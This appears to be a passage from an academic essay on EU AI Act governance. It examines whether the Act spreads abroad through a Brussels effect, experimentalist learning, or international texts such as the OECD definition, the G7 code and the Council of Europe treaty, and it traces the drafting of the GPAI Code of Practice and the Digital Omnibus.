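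People now use "Brussels effect" to mean several things. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four "Brussels effects", one of which is the extraterritorial application of EU law. It helps to treat that one separately, because a foreign developer that follows the Act for its customers in Lyon is obeying a law that binds it. Bradford's theory is useful for explaining why the same developer would also follow the Act for its customers in Toronto, where the Act doesn't require it to.

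### Bradford's five conditions

A Brussels effect requires five conditions. The first is that the EU's market must be large enough that foreign companies would rather comply than leave. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. The third is that the EU's rules must be strict compared with those elsewhere. If Japan's rules were stricter, a company that wanted a single worldwide product would build it to meet Japan's.

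The remaining conditions concern what the EU regulates. Bradford calls a target inelastic if it cannot move away to escape a rule. A bank can move its trading from Paris to New York, but a toymaker cannot move its French customers there. A developer likewise cannot escape the AI Act by moving its head office. Finally, the product or conduct must be non-divisible, or hard to split by market for legal, technical or economic reasons. For example, a company may be unable to separate Europeans' data from everyone else's, or may find one production line cheaper than two.

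Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to AI and applied the inelasticity condition to demand. If many European customers stop buying a product because compliance makes it more expensive or worse, the EU market shrinks and developers have less reason to stay. Siegmann and Anderljung expected demand for some of the affected products to be fairly inelastic.

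Market size is the easiest condition for the EU to meet. It has about 450 million consumers, and Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, thought large online platforms were unlikely to give up that market. Almada and Radu also found the EU's regulatory capacity fairly easy to show, since the EU had hired AI experts and had decades of experience with product safety law.

That second judgement looks less secure in 2026, because the standards for high-risk systems are late and many member states have been slow to name their authorities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two further doubts. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya, considers the AI Office under-resourced and thinks developers may end up leading the implementation of the Code of Practice. The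 policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that rules reaching across borders used to work because few politicians paid attention to them, and that this is no longer true. The AI Office has had its full powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to say whether these doubts are justified. But Bradford's theory requires a regulator that companies expect to act, and the forecasts for the AI Act mostly assumed there would be one.

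### From companies to legislatures

The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules outside the EU without being legally required to, and *de jure* when other states write similar rules into their own law. In Bradford's account, lobbying links the two.

Suppose two Canadian companies sell hiring software. One exports to Europe and spends €2 million a year to make the software it sells to all its customers meet EU rules. Its rival sells only in Canada and spends nothing. If Canada copied the EU rules, the exporter would spend almost nothing extra and the rival would have to spend €2 million a year, so the exporter has a reason to ask its government to copy them.

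The argument depends on the exporter already following the EU rules in Canada. If it sells a cheaper, non-compliant version there, a Canadian law would raise its costs too, and it would lobby against the law. When companies can split their products by market, they are therefore less likely to spread EU rules, either by following them abroad or by lobbying for similar domestic laws. The incentive to lobby for such laws is also likely to be weaker among developers of the largest models, because their main rivals also sell in Europe and a domestic law would put few competitors at a disadvantage.

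Siegmann and Anderljung list lobbying by exporters that already comply as only one of four routes to a de jure effect. A government may also copy EU rules because it thinks they are good, because the EU has promoted them in international bodies, or because the EU has made them a condition of trade. These other routes resemble imitation, socialisation and conditionality in Schimmelfennig's scheme. A foreign law that looks like the AI Act is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for Bradford's account. Evidence that exporters complied first and then lobbied for the law would be stronger.

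A de facto effect might even make a domestic law unnecessary. Schwab and colleagues conclude, following expert review, that Switzerland has almost no rules on GPAI because it relies on the reach of the EU Act.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal and before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They expected both effects for parts of the Act and made separate predictions for its different duties. The table gives their predictions about companies' conduct outside the EU.

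| Part of the Act | Forecast of a de facto effect | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Likely for some products, especially medical devices, some worker-management systems, certain legal technology and some biometric categorisation; less likely for credit scoring and various government uses | Multinationals serve some of these markets with one product, while others are more regional |
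| Foundation models (roughly, GPAI models) | Possible | Developers may want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default |
| Transparency | A modest chance | Removing a label that says "AI-generated" in other countries could look dishonest |
| Prohibitions | A small chance | A ban on subliminal techniques could affect the design of recommender systems; other bans could shape norms |

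Among the high-risk rules, they thought the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity might be particularly likely to spread. They expected this effect especially at large American technology companies.

They thought a de jure effect most likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU, because rules incompatible with the high-risk requirements would hinder that trade. They considered China more likely than the United States to adopt EU-inspired law, since it had often done so before. However, they did not expect China to protect individuals from the state's own use of AI. They also thought a Brussels effect more likely than a "Washington effect" or a "Beijing effect".

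The forecast is hard to check. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about the high-risk rules, which do not yet bind anyone, and predicted least for the prohibitions, which have applied the longest. Words such as "modest" also leave room for argument about what counts as success. They foresaw that lawmakers might add requirements for general-purpose models, as they later did, but could not say what these would be. Any check on these requirements now has to allow for California's 2025 law on frontier models, because an American developer that reports incidents at home may be doing so to comply with that law.

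Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written about the proposal, however, predicted influence beyond the EU's borders but only a limited Brussels effect.

### Can a developer split its model by market?

Much of the disagreement is about divisibility. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about it, one by the researcher Joel Christoph and one by Iradukunda.

Christoph's "The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect" (April 2026) contrasts AI with the case of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their data pipelines, storage and consent systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system running for other countries. Christoph argues that AI is different because a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents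 around it, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers whatever their own law requires. Keeping two tiers of documentation costs little because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

Iradukunda's "Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety" (October 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the Code. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model itself rather than to the systems built from it, and that because customising a model for each market would be expensive, the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the developers that sign it.

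Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, the most capable ones, because rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. This exception covers much the same models as Iradukunda's argument, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. How far the Code already requires such changes remains in dispute.

Only some of the measures in the Code of Practice seem hard to limit to the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories commit to documenting the models they distribute within the EU, so a developer can confine that work to Europe. The safety measures in ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) are more varied, and include filtering training data and staging access to a model. Filtering changes what the model learns, so a developer that wanted an unfiltered version for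 other markets would have to train a second model. But a developer could stage access in Europe, opening the model to a few users before everyone else, and release the same model to everyone in Brazil on the first day. A measure can therefore concern the model, as Iradukunda says, and still be easy to limit to one market.

Some duties spread simply because information is hard to confine. Anyone in Toronto can read the training summary that a developer publishes for the EU. A developer that finds a dangerous capability while testing a model for the AI Office still knows about it when selling the model in Brazil, whether or not it acts on that knowledge there.

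Reports written for the EU could also serve regulators elsewhere. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team preparing its first report under the Code, which can write a package for Europe alone or one that other regulators can also use. If the AI Office required a standard summary of who tested the model, with what access and by what methods, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on it without repeating the tests. If the Office accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template and the team may have to write five packages. Christoph thinks relying on the EU summary, the cheaper option, would appeal most to countries that import AI. Countries with industrial ambitions may prefer their own assurance schemes, even if they cost more, to build local expertise.

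The law also limits how far a developer can separate its markets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. A developer that sells a weaker model in Europe and keeps a stronger one in-house cannot assume that the Act doesn't apply to the stronger one.

### When one version costs less than two

Suppose a developer plans to train a new model and must meet three duties for its EU customers. For each duty, it can apply the EU version everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world. The costs below are invented and in millions of euros. The third column includes sales the developer would lose outside Europe because the compliant version is less useful there.

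| Duty | Complying in the EU | Extra cost of the EU version elsewhere | Extra cost of a second version | Total with one version | Total with two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Filtering the training data | 10 | 15 | 80 | 25 | 90 |
| Filter on the model's output | 4 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The developer filters its training data for the whole world because training a second model would cost 80. It supplies the technical file and applies the output filter only in Europe, because leaving a document out of a delivery or switching off a filter by location costs very little. A single worldwide version is cheaper whenever the figure in the third column is lower than the figure in the fourth.

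The cost of complying in the EU does not affect that choice, because it appears in both totals. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act imposes significant compliance costs on American companies and could deter investment in AI. Even if that is right, those costs mainly affect whether the companies stay in the EU, rather than whether they apply the Act's rules outside Europe. In the example, the cheapest combination costs 36 (6 + 25 + 5). A developer that earns a profit of 100 in the EU before these costs will stay, while one that earns 30 will leave, and none of the three duties will spread through it.

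Timing can reverse the result. If the EU announces the rule on training data after the developer has already trained an unfiltered model, the developer must spend another 80 on training a filtered model for Europe, plus 10 on the filtering. Using the new model everywhere adds the 15 in extra costs elsewhere, for a total of 105. Keeping the old model in service outside Europe might add only 2, for a total of 92, which makes splitting the market cheaper. This is one way to understand Christoph's claim that EU requirements can shape frontier models only if the EU specifies them early enough. Siegmann and Anderljung make a related point about "early forking", where two versions have to diverge early in development and the company must then maintain both.

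The example also shows how a document could spread. Suppose Australia starts to require a technical file. Writing a separate one costs 4, but if the Australian regulator accepts the EU format, adapting the existing file costs 1. The developer would then prefer to use the EU file in both places, for a total cost of 6 instead of 9. This saving depends on the Australian government's decision to accept the EU format, so the theory must again include the choices of a state.

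Real developers can't fill in such a table with much confidence, especially the lost sales. The table also leaves out some of their reasons, such as the embarrassment of offering a less safe model to poorer countries. Still, the comparison shows why a single answer for the whole Act would be a mistake.

### Spreading the form without the protection

Almada and Radu accept that the AI Act may well have a Brussels effect, but they argue that other countries could adopt its methods and end up with weak protection for fundamental rights. The EU presents the Act as a way of promoting European values, including those rights.

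The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and protecting fundamental rights is not sufficient on its own as a basis for a law like the AI Act. The Act therefore relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to align national rules for the sake of the single market. Lawmakers modelled the Act on product safety law, which the EU had used for decades and other countries already knew.

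Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works fairly well for a machine that might injure its operator, but many rights violations are hard to express this way. Suppose a hiring program slightly lowers the scores of applicants who took time off to care for relatives. The effect at any one employer may be too small to count as serious. But if hundreds of employers use similar programs, the same people may be turned down for one job after another, even though each program passed its assessment.

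Almada and Radu also object to who makes the decisions. The requirements for high-risk systems are abstract, so providers have to turn legal principles into software themselves or rely on technical standards written by private bodies whose discussions are seldom open to the public. Providers also usually check their own compliance. A company can easily use the same procedure in other countries, but a question about discrimination may be settled this way without any court or parliament considering it.

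This complicates Bradford's condition that the rules be strict. The Act can be strict as a product safety law but still do little to protect rights. The more widely it spreads, the more countries will also have adopted its gaps. Almada and Radu feared that this could hurt the EU by making the gaps harder to close through international treaties. Their example was the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which was then under negotiation. They thought the EU's position risked turning the treaty into a means of spreading the Act's approach.

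Almada and Radu's article appeared in February 2024, before the Act became law, and it mostly predicts a danger rather than documenting one. A country that copies the Act may also have a strong constitution or an active court that fills the gaps, and they acknowledge that states can protect rights directly. But inside the EU, the Act operates alongside the GDPR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A country that borrows only the Act gets its procedures without those protections, yet anyone measuring the EU's influence by counting similar statutes would count that country as a success.

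### Companies without a state in between

Bradford's account explains better than Radaelli's how an EU rule can reach a company that no other government requires to follow it. The nearest mechanism in Radaelli's list, regulatory competition, also begins with market incentives, but it ends with governments changing their rules. In a de facto Brussels effect, the company's home government may be indifferent or openly hostile to the rule. Bradford's account also predicts which duties companies will apply outside the EU. For example, its conditions give a reason to expect that a developer will filter all its training data but write technical files only for Europe, a pattern that Radaelli's outcomes can describe but not predict.

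A company can comply with EU rules without anyone there changing their mind about them. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accuse Bradford of treating compliance as agreement with European values. Their main example is Meta, which changed its global data systems because of the GDPR. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has been fined heavily for breaches, including €1.2 billion in May 2023. Mei and Broyde conclude that it complied because non-compliance was expensive. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the spread of EU rules as proof of their moral appeal, but it doesn't much weaken Bradford's mechanism, which works just as well if executives dislike the rules.

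The five conditions also largely leave out domestic politics. They describe the EU, its rules and the products those rules cover, which are the same for every foreign country. They therefore cannot explain why exporters persuade one legislature to copy the Act but fail with another whose country trades just as much with Europe. A researcher needs the domestic side of Radaelli's framework, such as veto players and legislators' beliefs, to explain that difference.

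The difference would become clearest if the EU repealed a rule. A developer that had followed it only to save the cost of a second version would have no reason to continue, while one that had institutionalised the rule might keep following it. While the rule remains in force, the two developers can have the same procedures and costs.

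## The case that the Act is one model among several

Radaelli and Bradford both start with a rule made in Brussels and trace its effects abroad. Some scholars think it is better to start with the choice facing foreign legislators. A legislator in Santiago or Nairobi who wants to regulate AI can draw on the AI Act, a G7 code of conduct, a Council of Europe treaty and the laws of several other countries. The optimists among these scholars believe that governments, including the EU's, are learning from one another. The sceptics think the Act is too specific to Europe to be widely adopted elsewhere, and that foreign governments have become less willing to accept EU technology law.

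### Experimentalist governance

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the political scientist Ben Crum borrows the theory of experimentalist governance from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes a setting in which independent jurisdictions face the same problem, are deeply uncertain about which measures will work, and have no central authority to set rules. They share broad "framework goals", such as safety and innovation, but each chooses its own priorities and instruments. They monitor one another's results and copy selectively, depending on how similar they judge their circumstances to be. Policies may eventually converge on whatever works, or stay different where circumstances differ.

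Suppose, as an invented example, that the EU requires developers to report serious incidents within two days, Canada allows a month, and Japan only asks for voluntary reports. After two years, officials compare results. The EU has received hundreds of reports with too little detail to use, Canada has fewer but better ones, and Japan has almost none. Japan then makes reporting mandatory, with Canada's deadline and the EU's definition of an incident, and the EU lengthens its own deadline. The EU has influenced Japan but has also learned from Canada, and nobody has set a global standard.

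Crum places the Brussels effect and the idea of the Act as one model among several on a spectrum, rather than treating them as opposites. At one end, the EU sets the world's rules. He argues from two comparisons that the AI Act belongs nearer the other end.

Earlier EU digital laws dealt with harms such as breaches of privacy and defamation, for which lawmakers had long-standing rules to build on. AI adds harms that are much harder to foresee, including disruption of the job market and systems that escape human control. Crum also thinks AI companies need regulation more than internet companies did, because they cannot win customers' trust by vouching for their own products. If so, demand for rules will arise in every jurisdiction, regardless of what the EU does.

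Crum also notes that a few platforms, such as Meta and Google, spread the GDPR abroad, and that their networks made it awkward to serve Europeans separately. He expects AI applications to be more like plug-ins. A carmaker, for example, can replace one AI model with another and sell a different version in each country. Governments also buy many large AI systems themselves and can write their own requirements into the contract.

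Crum's argument is more convincing for applications than for the models they are built on. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report from a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, describes frontier models as apparently concentrated in a few mostly American firms and the rest of the industry as more fragmented. The argument therefore counts against a Brussels effect for hiring software or medical devices, but much less so for the duties on GPAI models.

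The second comparison compares the Act's content with what a global template would need. Crum reasons that a template should be clear and coherent, and he finds few parts of the Act that are. The prohibitions are concrete, as are the duties to register systems and to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Most of the rest requires companies to follow a procedure of assessing risks and documenting and justifying their choices. Fines become likely only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem.

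Crum also sees national supervision of most high-risk systems and central supervision of GPAI models as competing designs within the Act. Strong control of the models might make many checks on individual systems unnecessary, or checks on systems might come to determine how developers build models. Crum doubts that another country would copy both designs while the EU keeps its own options open. He also expects foreign ideas to enter the Act, because the European standards bodies and the experts who draft codes of practice work closely with colleagues elsewhere.

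Open-ended rules may still spread to other countries. EU product safety law has long set general requirements and left manufacturers to work out how to meet them, and other countries have borrowed from it. A vague duty may even be easier to copy, since a legislature can adopt the words and decide later what they mean.

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, partly supports Crum, because the Act has proved as open to revision as he expected. But experimentalism requires revision through learning, and much of the evidence points to other causes. The preamble cites problems within Europe, namely delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* also points to outside pressure, citing a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies pushed back. Changing the rules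 under such pressure does not necessarily mean the Commission learned that they were wrong.

### A law built for European institutions

The legal scholar Marco Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to be influential but less so than the GDPR, because it relies on institutions that few other countries have. An expert group convened by the Commission had recommended an approach based on principles and adapted to each sector, but the Commission chose the product safety model, which European authorities already knew how to run. A country without their experience would have to train inspectors and find technical experts before most of the Act's 113 articles had any practical effect.

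The other obstacle Almada identifies is that the Act contains bargains between European interests. The negotiations almost failed over the chapter on general-purpose AI models, because France and Germany, among others, did not want to stifle local start-ups. The final text is a compromise between them and legislators who wanted stricter rules. A Chilean legislator has no particular reason to copy that compromise.

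The Act also depends on the rest of EU law. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. It found partial coverage of four, including fraud and cyberattacks, and almost no direct coverage of the other four, which include biological weapons and the deliberate release of destructive AI agents. Many of these gaps are deliberate, because criminal law, the Digital Services Act and other European laws already deal with part of the problem. The Institute thinks other countries are unlikely to import all of those laws, so copying the Act would leave them less protected than the EU.

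Some of these gaps have since narrowed. The Institute criticised the Act for not banning AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent, but the Omnibus has now banned both. Signatories to the Code of Practice must also assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the Code is a separate, voluntary document, so a country copying the Act would have to find and adapt it too.

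Weak institutions can also be a reason to copy the Act. Almada suggests that a country with few experts might follow it to free-ride on the work of EU regulators. If a European authority has already examined a program that screens job applicants, a small country could rely on the findings without hiring its own engineers. If so, some of the countries that copy the Act most closely could be ones that would struggle to enforce it alone.

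### Few copies, depending on what counts as one

In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Anda Bologa found that few countries had followed the Act. Peru stood out, with two AI laws that resemble it, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. (Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.) Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter approaches.

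Bologa's explanation is mostly about complexity and cost. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers find difficult, and it makes companies pay for compliance before they can sell anything. Britain and Japan let them release a product and monitor it afterwards. She overstates the cost when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors, since most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves. But the documentation is still expensive for a small company, and a government that wants to attract start-ups might reasonably avoid it.

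How many laws count as copies of the Act depends on the test used. Bologa treats South Korea's AI Basic Act as a departure from the EU model because it has no outright bans, requires no outside audit before release and caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Almada counts the same law as a probable case of EU influence because it divides AI into tiers of risk and regulates them with familiar tools. They largely agree on what the law contains, but Bologa asks whether South Korea adopted the EU's obligations, while Almada asks whether its legislators now think about AI in a similar way. Radaelli's framework covers both questions, since it separates public policy from beliefs and ways of talking.

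Almada lists other kinds of influence that a search for similar statutes would miss. A foreign court might follow the EU's Court of Justice when interpreting its own law, and a company might use European technical standards to decide what "adequate testing" means in another country. These effects are plausible, but most of the standards are unfinished, so there is little to observe yet.

### The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe

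Countries that do not copy the Act can still work from international texts. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding principles calling for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and accountable. The OECD also wrote a definition of an AI system, which the Act incorporates, according to Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). Two countries that use this definition can understand each other's laws more easily, even if their requirements have little in common.

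The G7's Hiroshima Process is closer to the Act's rules on GPAI models. The G7 began it in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that year published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, share information about incidents, protect their models against theft and publish what the systems can and cannot do. These measures overlap heavily with the Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. A Japanese developer that sets up incident reporting may therefore be following the G7 code, the AI Act or both.

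The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so it can bind the states that join it. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU.) Its parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for oversight, give people a way to challenge violations of their rights, and assess risks to those rights. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks by other means. The Convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not contain the Act's detailed product requirements or fines.

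The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 with ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. Signatories must ratify the treaty before it binds them, and it could enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe.

The Convention is an alternative to the Act but is not entirely independent of it. The EU negotiated it as a bloc and, according to Almada, explicitly aimed to keep it aligned with the Act. The Council of Europe adopted the Convention in May 2024, shortly before the Act became law but three years after the Commission proposed the Act, and Almada thinks the Act arguably influenced it. The Convention still emphasises individual rights more than the Act, which takes a product safety approach.

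This makes Switzerland difficult to classify. Bologa reports that it has rejected the Act's approach and will implement the Convention through targeted changes to existing laws, while trying to stay compatible with the EU. Anyone counting the countries that copied the Act would leave Switzerland out. But if the EU shaped a provision of the Convention, Switzerland could adopt an EU idea through the treaty without its parliament debating the Act.

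These lighter texts suit many governments. CERRE groups Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others as "middle powers", which face powerful AI companies based largely abroad and favour multilateral harmonisation and soft law. It recommends that the EU develop a shared model with them, which would mean accepting some of their preferences and moderating its own controls.

### Washington's opposition and the EU's renewed push

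Events under Donald Trump have strengthened Leicht's argument that cross-border technology rules depended on political inattention. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines on American technology companies. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. According to Echikson and Bologa's *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (2026), Trump called the penalties illegal, spoke of opening a formal trade investigation and threatened tariffs if the EU did not reverse them.

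Such threats make enforcement riskier, since a fine on an American company could now cost European exporters far more than the fine brings in. They may also discourage imitators. CEPA's *Is the Brussels effect losing steam* says Britain, South Korea and Japan have narrowed their rules or stepped back from enforcing them, citing both American pressure and the governments' own wish for economic growth. Most of this evidence concerns competition law, though, so the first large fine on an American developer under the AI Act would test Leicht's argument much better.

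The United States has also opposed cooperation that does not involve EU law. France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, proposed a high-level group to assess the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026) relays Politico's report that the United States rejected the plan and asked the other members to wait for its own evaluation. A White House official said the group would create needless bureaucracy. This is a problem for Crum as well as for Bradford. Governments can learn from one another only if they share what they find, and many of the leading developers are American.

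The November 2026 midterm elections gave EU officials some hope. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned for AI safety rules, won both chambers of Congress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

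Echikson and Bologa are cautious, because Trump keeps his veto and his powers over trade and foreign policy. He has not softened his position since the vote. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen later that month he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while China's Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control.

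The EU's requests look more like experimentalism than the export of a finished law. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela as wanting to work with others on "model evaluation, verification, peer-reviewing" and AI security. France's initiative after the elections, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), takes a similar approach, proposing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It lists the Hiroshima Process and the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul among the efforts that laid the groundwork, but does not list the AI Act, which France helped to make.

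The omission is only weak evidence that the Act had no influence. The Call's priorities include transparency, incident reporting and risk management, which the Act also covers. A French government that hoped to win over Americans had good reason not to advertise an EU law. The EU may also try to write parts of the Act into a global agreement, as it tried to align the Council of Europe's treaty with the Act.

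### When borrowing from several models is still Europeanisation

A defender of Radaelli's framework can accept most of Crum's account. Radaelli's definition requires the EU rule to come first but allows for other sources. His mechanisms also include learning through repeated contact, which is close to what Crum describes.

Suppose Chile's AI law adopts the G7 code's testing duty, the Council of Europe's right to challenge decisions and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. If Chilean officials then use that definition to decide which reports to investigate, incident reporting in Chile has been partly Europeanised, but the rest of the law has not. This reply works only for particular provisions that change what people do. If one borrowed phrase were enough to make a whole law European, nearly every AI law since 2021 might qualify, and the term would be as stretched as Radaelli feared.

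One way to tell learning from imitation is to check when a country copied a rule, because governments cannot learn from a rule's results before it has any. A country that has already copied the Act's high-risk rules may admire the EU or want to protect its exports, but it has not seen those rules work. The prohibitions and the GPAI duties already apply, so they are better places to look for experimentalist learning.

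Drafting records could also help show which reading fits. Crum's would fit well if officials compared the Act with Japanese and Californian rules and chose based on reported results. If they started from the EU text and mainly discussed what to delete, the better fit would be Radaelli's reading where they were persuaded by the rule, or Bradford's where they were worried about market access.

Crum's account also implies that we should see the EU learning from other countries. It would be strong evidence for his account if the EU amended the Act to adopt a foreign reporting deadline because that deadline had produced better reports. If the EU revised the Act several times without ever drawing on experience abroad, while other countries kept borrowing from the Act, it would be hard to describe them all as learning from one another.

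## Were the rules first made in the EU?

If governments learn from one another, as Crum believes, a rule can start anywhere. Radaelli's definition of Europeanisation covers only rules "first defined and consolidated" in EU policy-making. A foreign law that resembles the AI Act might therefore not be evidence of Europeanisation if the EU took the rule from elsewhere or has not yet settled what the rule is.

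"First" could mean that nobody had the rule before the EU did, or only that the EU settled the rule before the country in question took it up. Radaelli's sentence contrasts "first" with "then", which suggests that he meant an order of events and did not require originality. His monetary policy example supports this reading. The belief that central banks should above all keep prices stable was German before it was European, yet he counts its spread to other member states as a transformation.

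A rule can therefore come from outside the EU institutions and still qualify. But Germany brought its belief into the EU, and the other members received it there. The South Korean or Canadian government can take a rule from an American company or an international organisation without going through the EU.

### The definition of AI and the OECD

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex, such as machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act has no such list and instead describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Almost all of this wording is in the definition that the OECD adopted in November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators reached a political deal on the Act.

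The OECD was clearly the immediate source of the definition, but it may also have borrowed from the Commission. The OECD's 2019 definition listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The Commission added "content" in 2021, and the OECD included it in 2023. By then ChatGPT had made the omission obvious, so the OECD did not need the Commission to point it out. However, most EU countries belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work, so the two groups of drafters had some contact.

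A Canadian or Japanese law with the same definition is poor evidence of EU influence, because both countries are OECD members and helped to agree the text.

The EU has a better claim to have originated the category of general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues trace it, as a regulatory concept, to the AI Act. Some of the vocabulary is older, though. The Act's definition refers to training with "self-supervision at scale", a phrase Stanford researchers used in 2021 when they introduced the term "foundation model". The EU turned a research term into a legal category with duties attached.

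### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when arranging the drafting of codes, and allowed it to invite providers to participate. Work on the Code of Practice for GPAI models began in September 2024 with a meeting of almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and delivered the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

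Several of these experts worked outside the Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

American developers commented on the drafts like other participants, but they also attended separate workshops for model providers. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The workshops gave developers a chance to influence the Code, but a researcher would have to compare their comments with successive drafts to establish which sentences the developers changed.

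The developers' earlier documents are better evidence of their influence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each described dangerous capabilities a model might acquire, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company would take if tests found them.

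On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Mistral was the only one based in the EU. Ministers of the member states gave the AI Act their final approval the same day. The Act already required evaluation and risk mitigation, but the Code that explained how to do both came 14 months later.

| Element | Developers' frameworks and the Seoul commitments | The Code's safety chapter |
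|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Companies publish one voluntarily | Signatories write one and give it to the AI Office |
| Danger levels set in advance | Thresholds for capabilities or risks | Tiers of systemic risk, with criteria for what is acceptable |
| Response to excessive risk | A promise not to develop or deploy the model | A commitment to proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
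| Account of each model | Some companies publish one | A report to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | No common deadline for telling a regulator | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The first three rows show a close resemblance, and the companies had the ideas first. They may have written their frameworks in anticipation of EU regulation, since the European Parliament had proposed duties for foundation models in June 2023. A more immediate cause was the British government's request that leading developers publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

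A safety framework at one of these companies today is therefore weak evidence of Europeanisation. The last two rows are more promising because they involve a public authority that the companies' own documents had not given a comparable role.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A rule reasonably counts as "consolidated" if the EU has fixed it firmly enough for others to know what they would be adopting. It may still change, since no law is ever completely settled.

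The EU soon amended the AI Act through the Omnibus. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the negotiators' agreement to 7 May 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

The postponement will have lasting effects because of a rule on older products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending law, having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same system. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030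 in any case.

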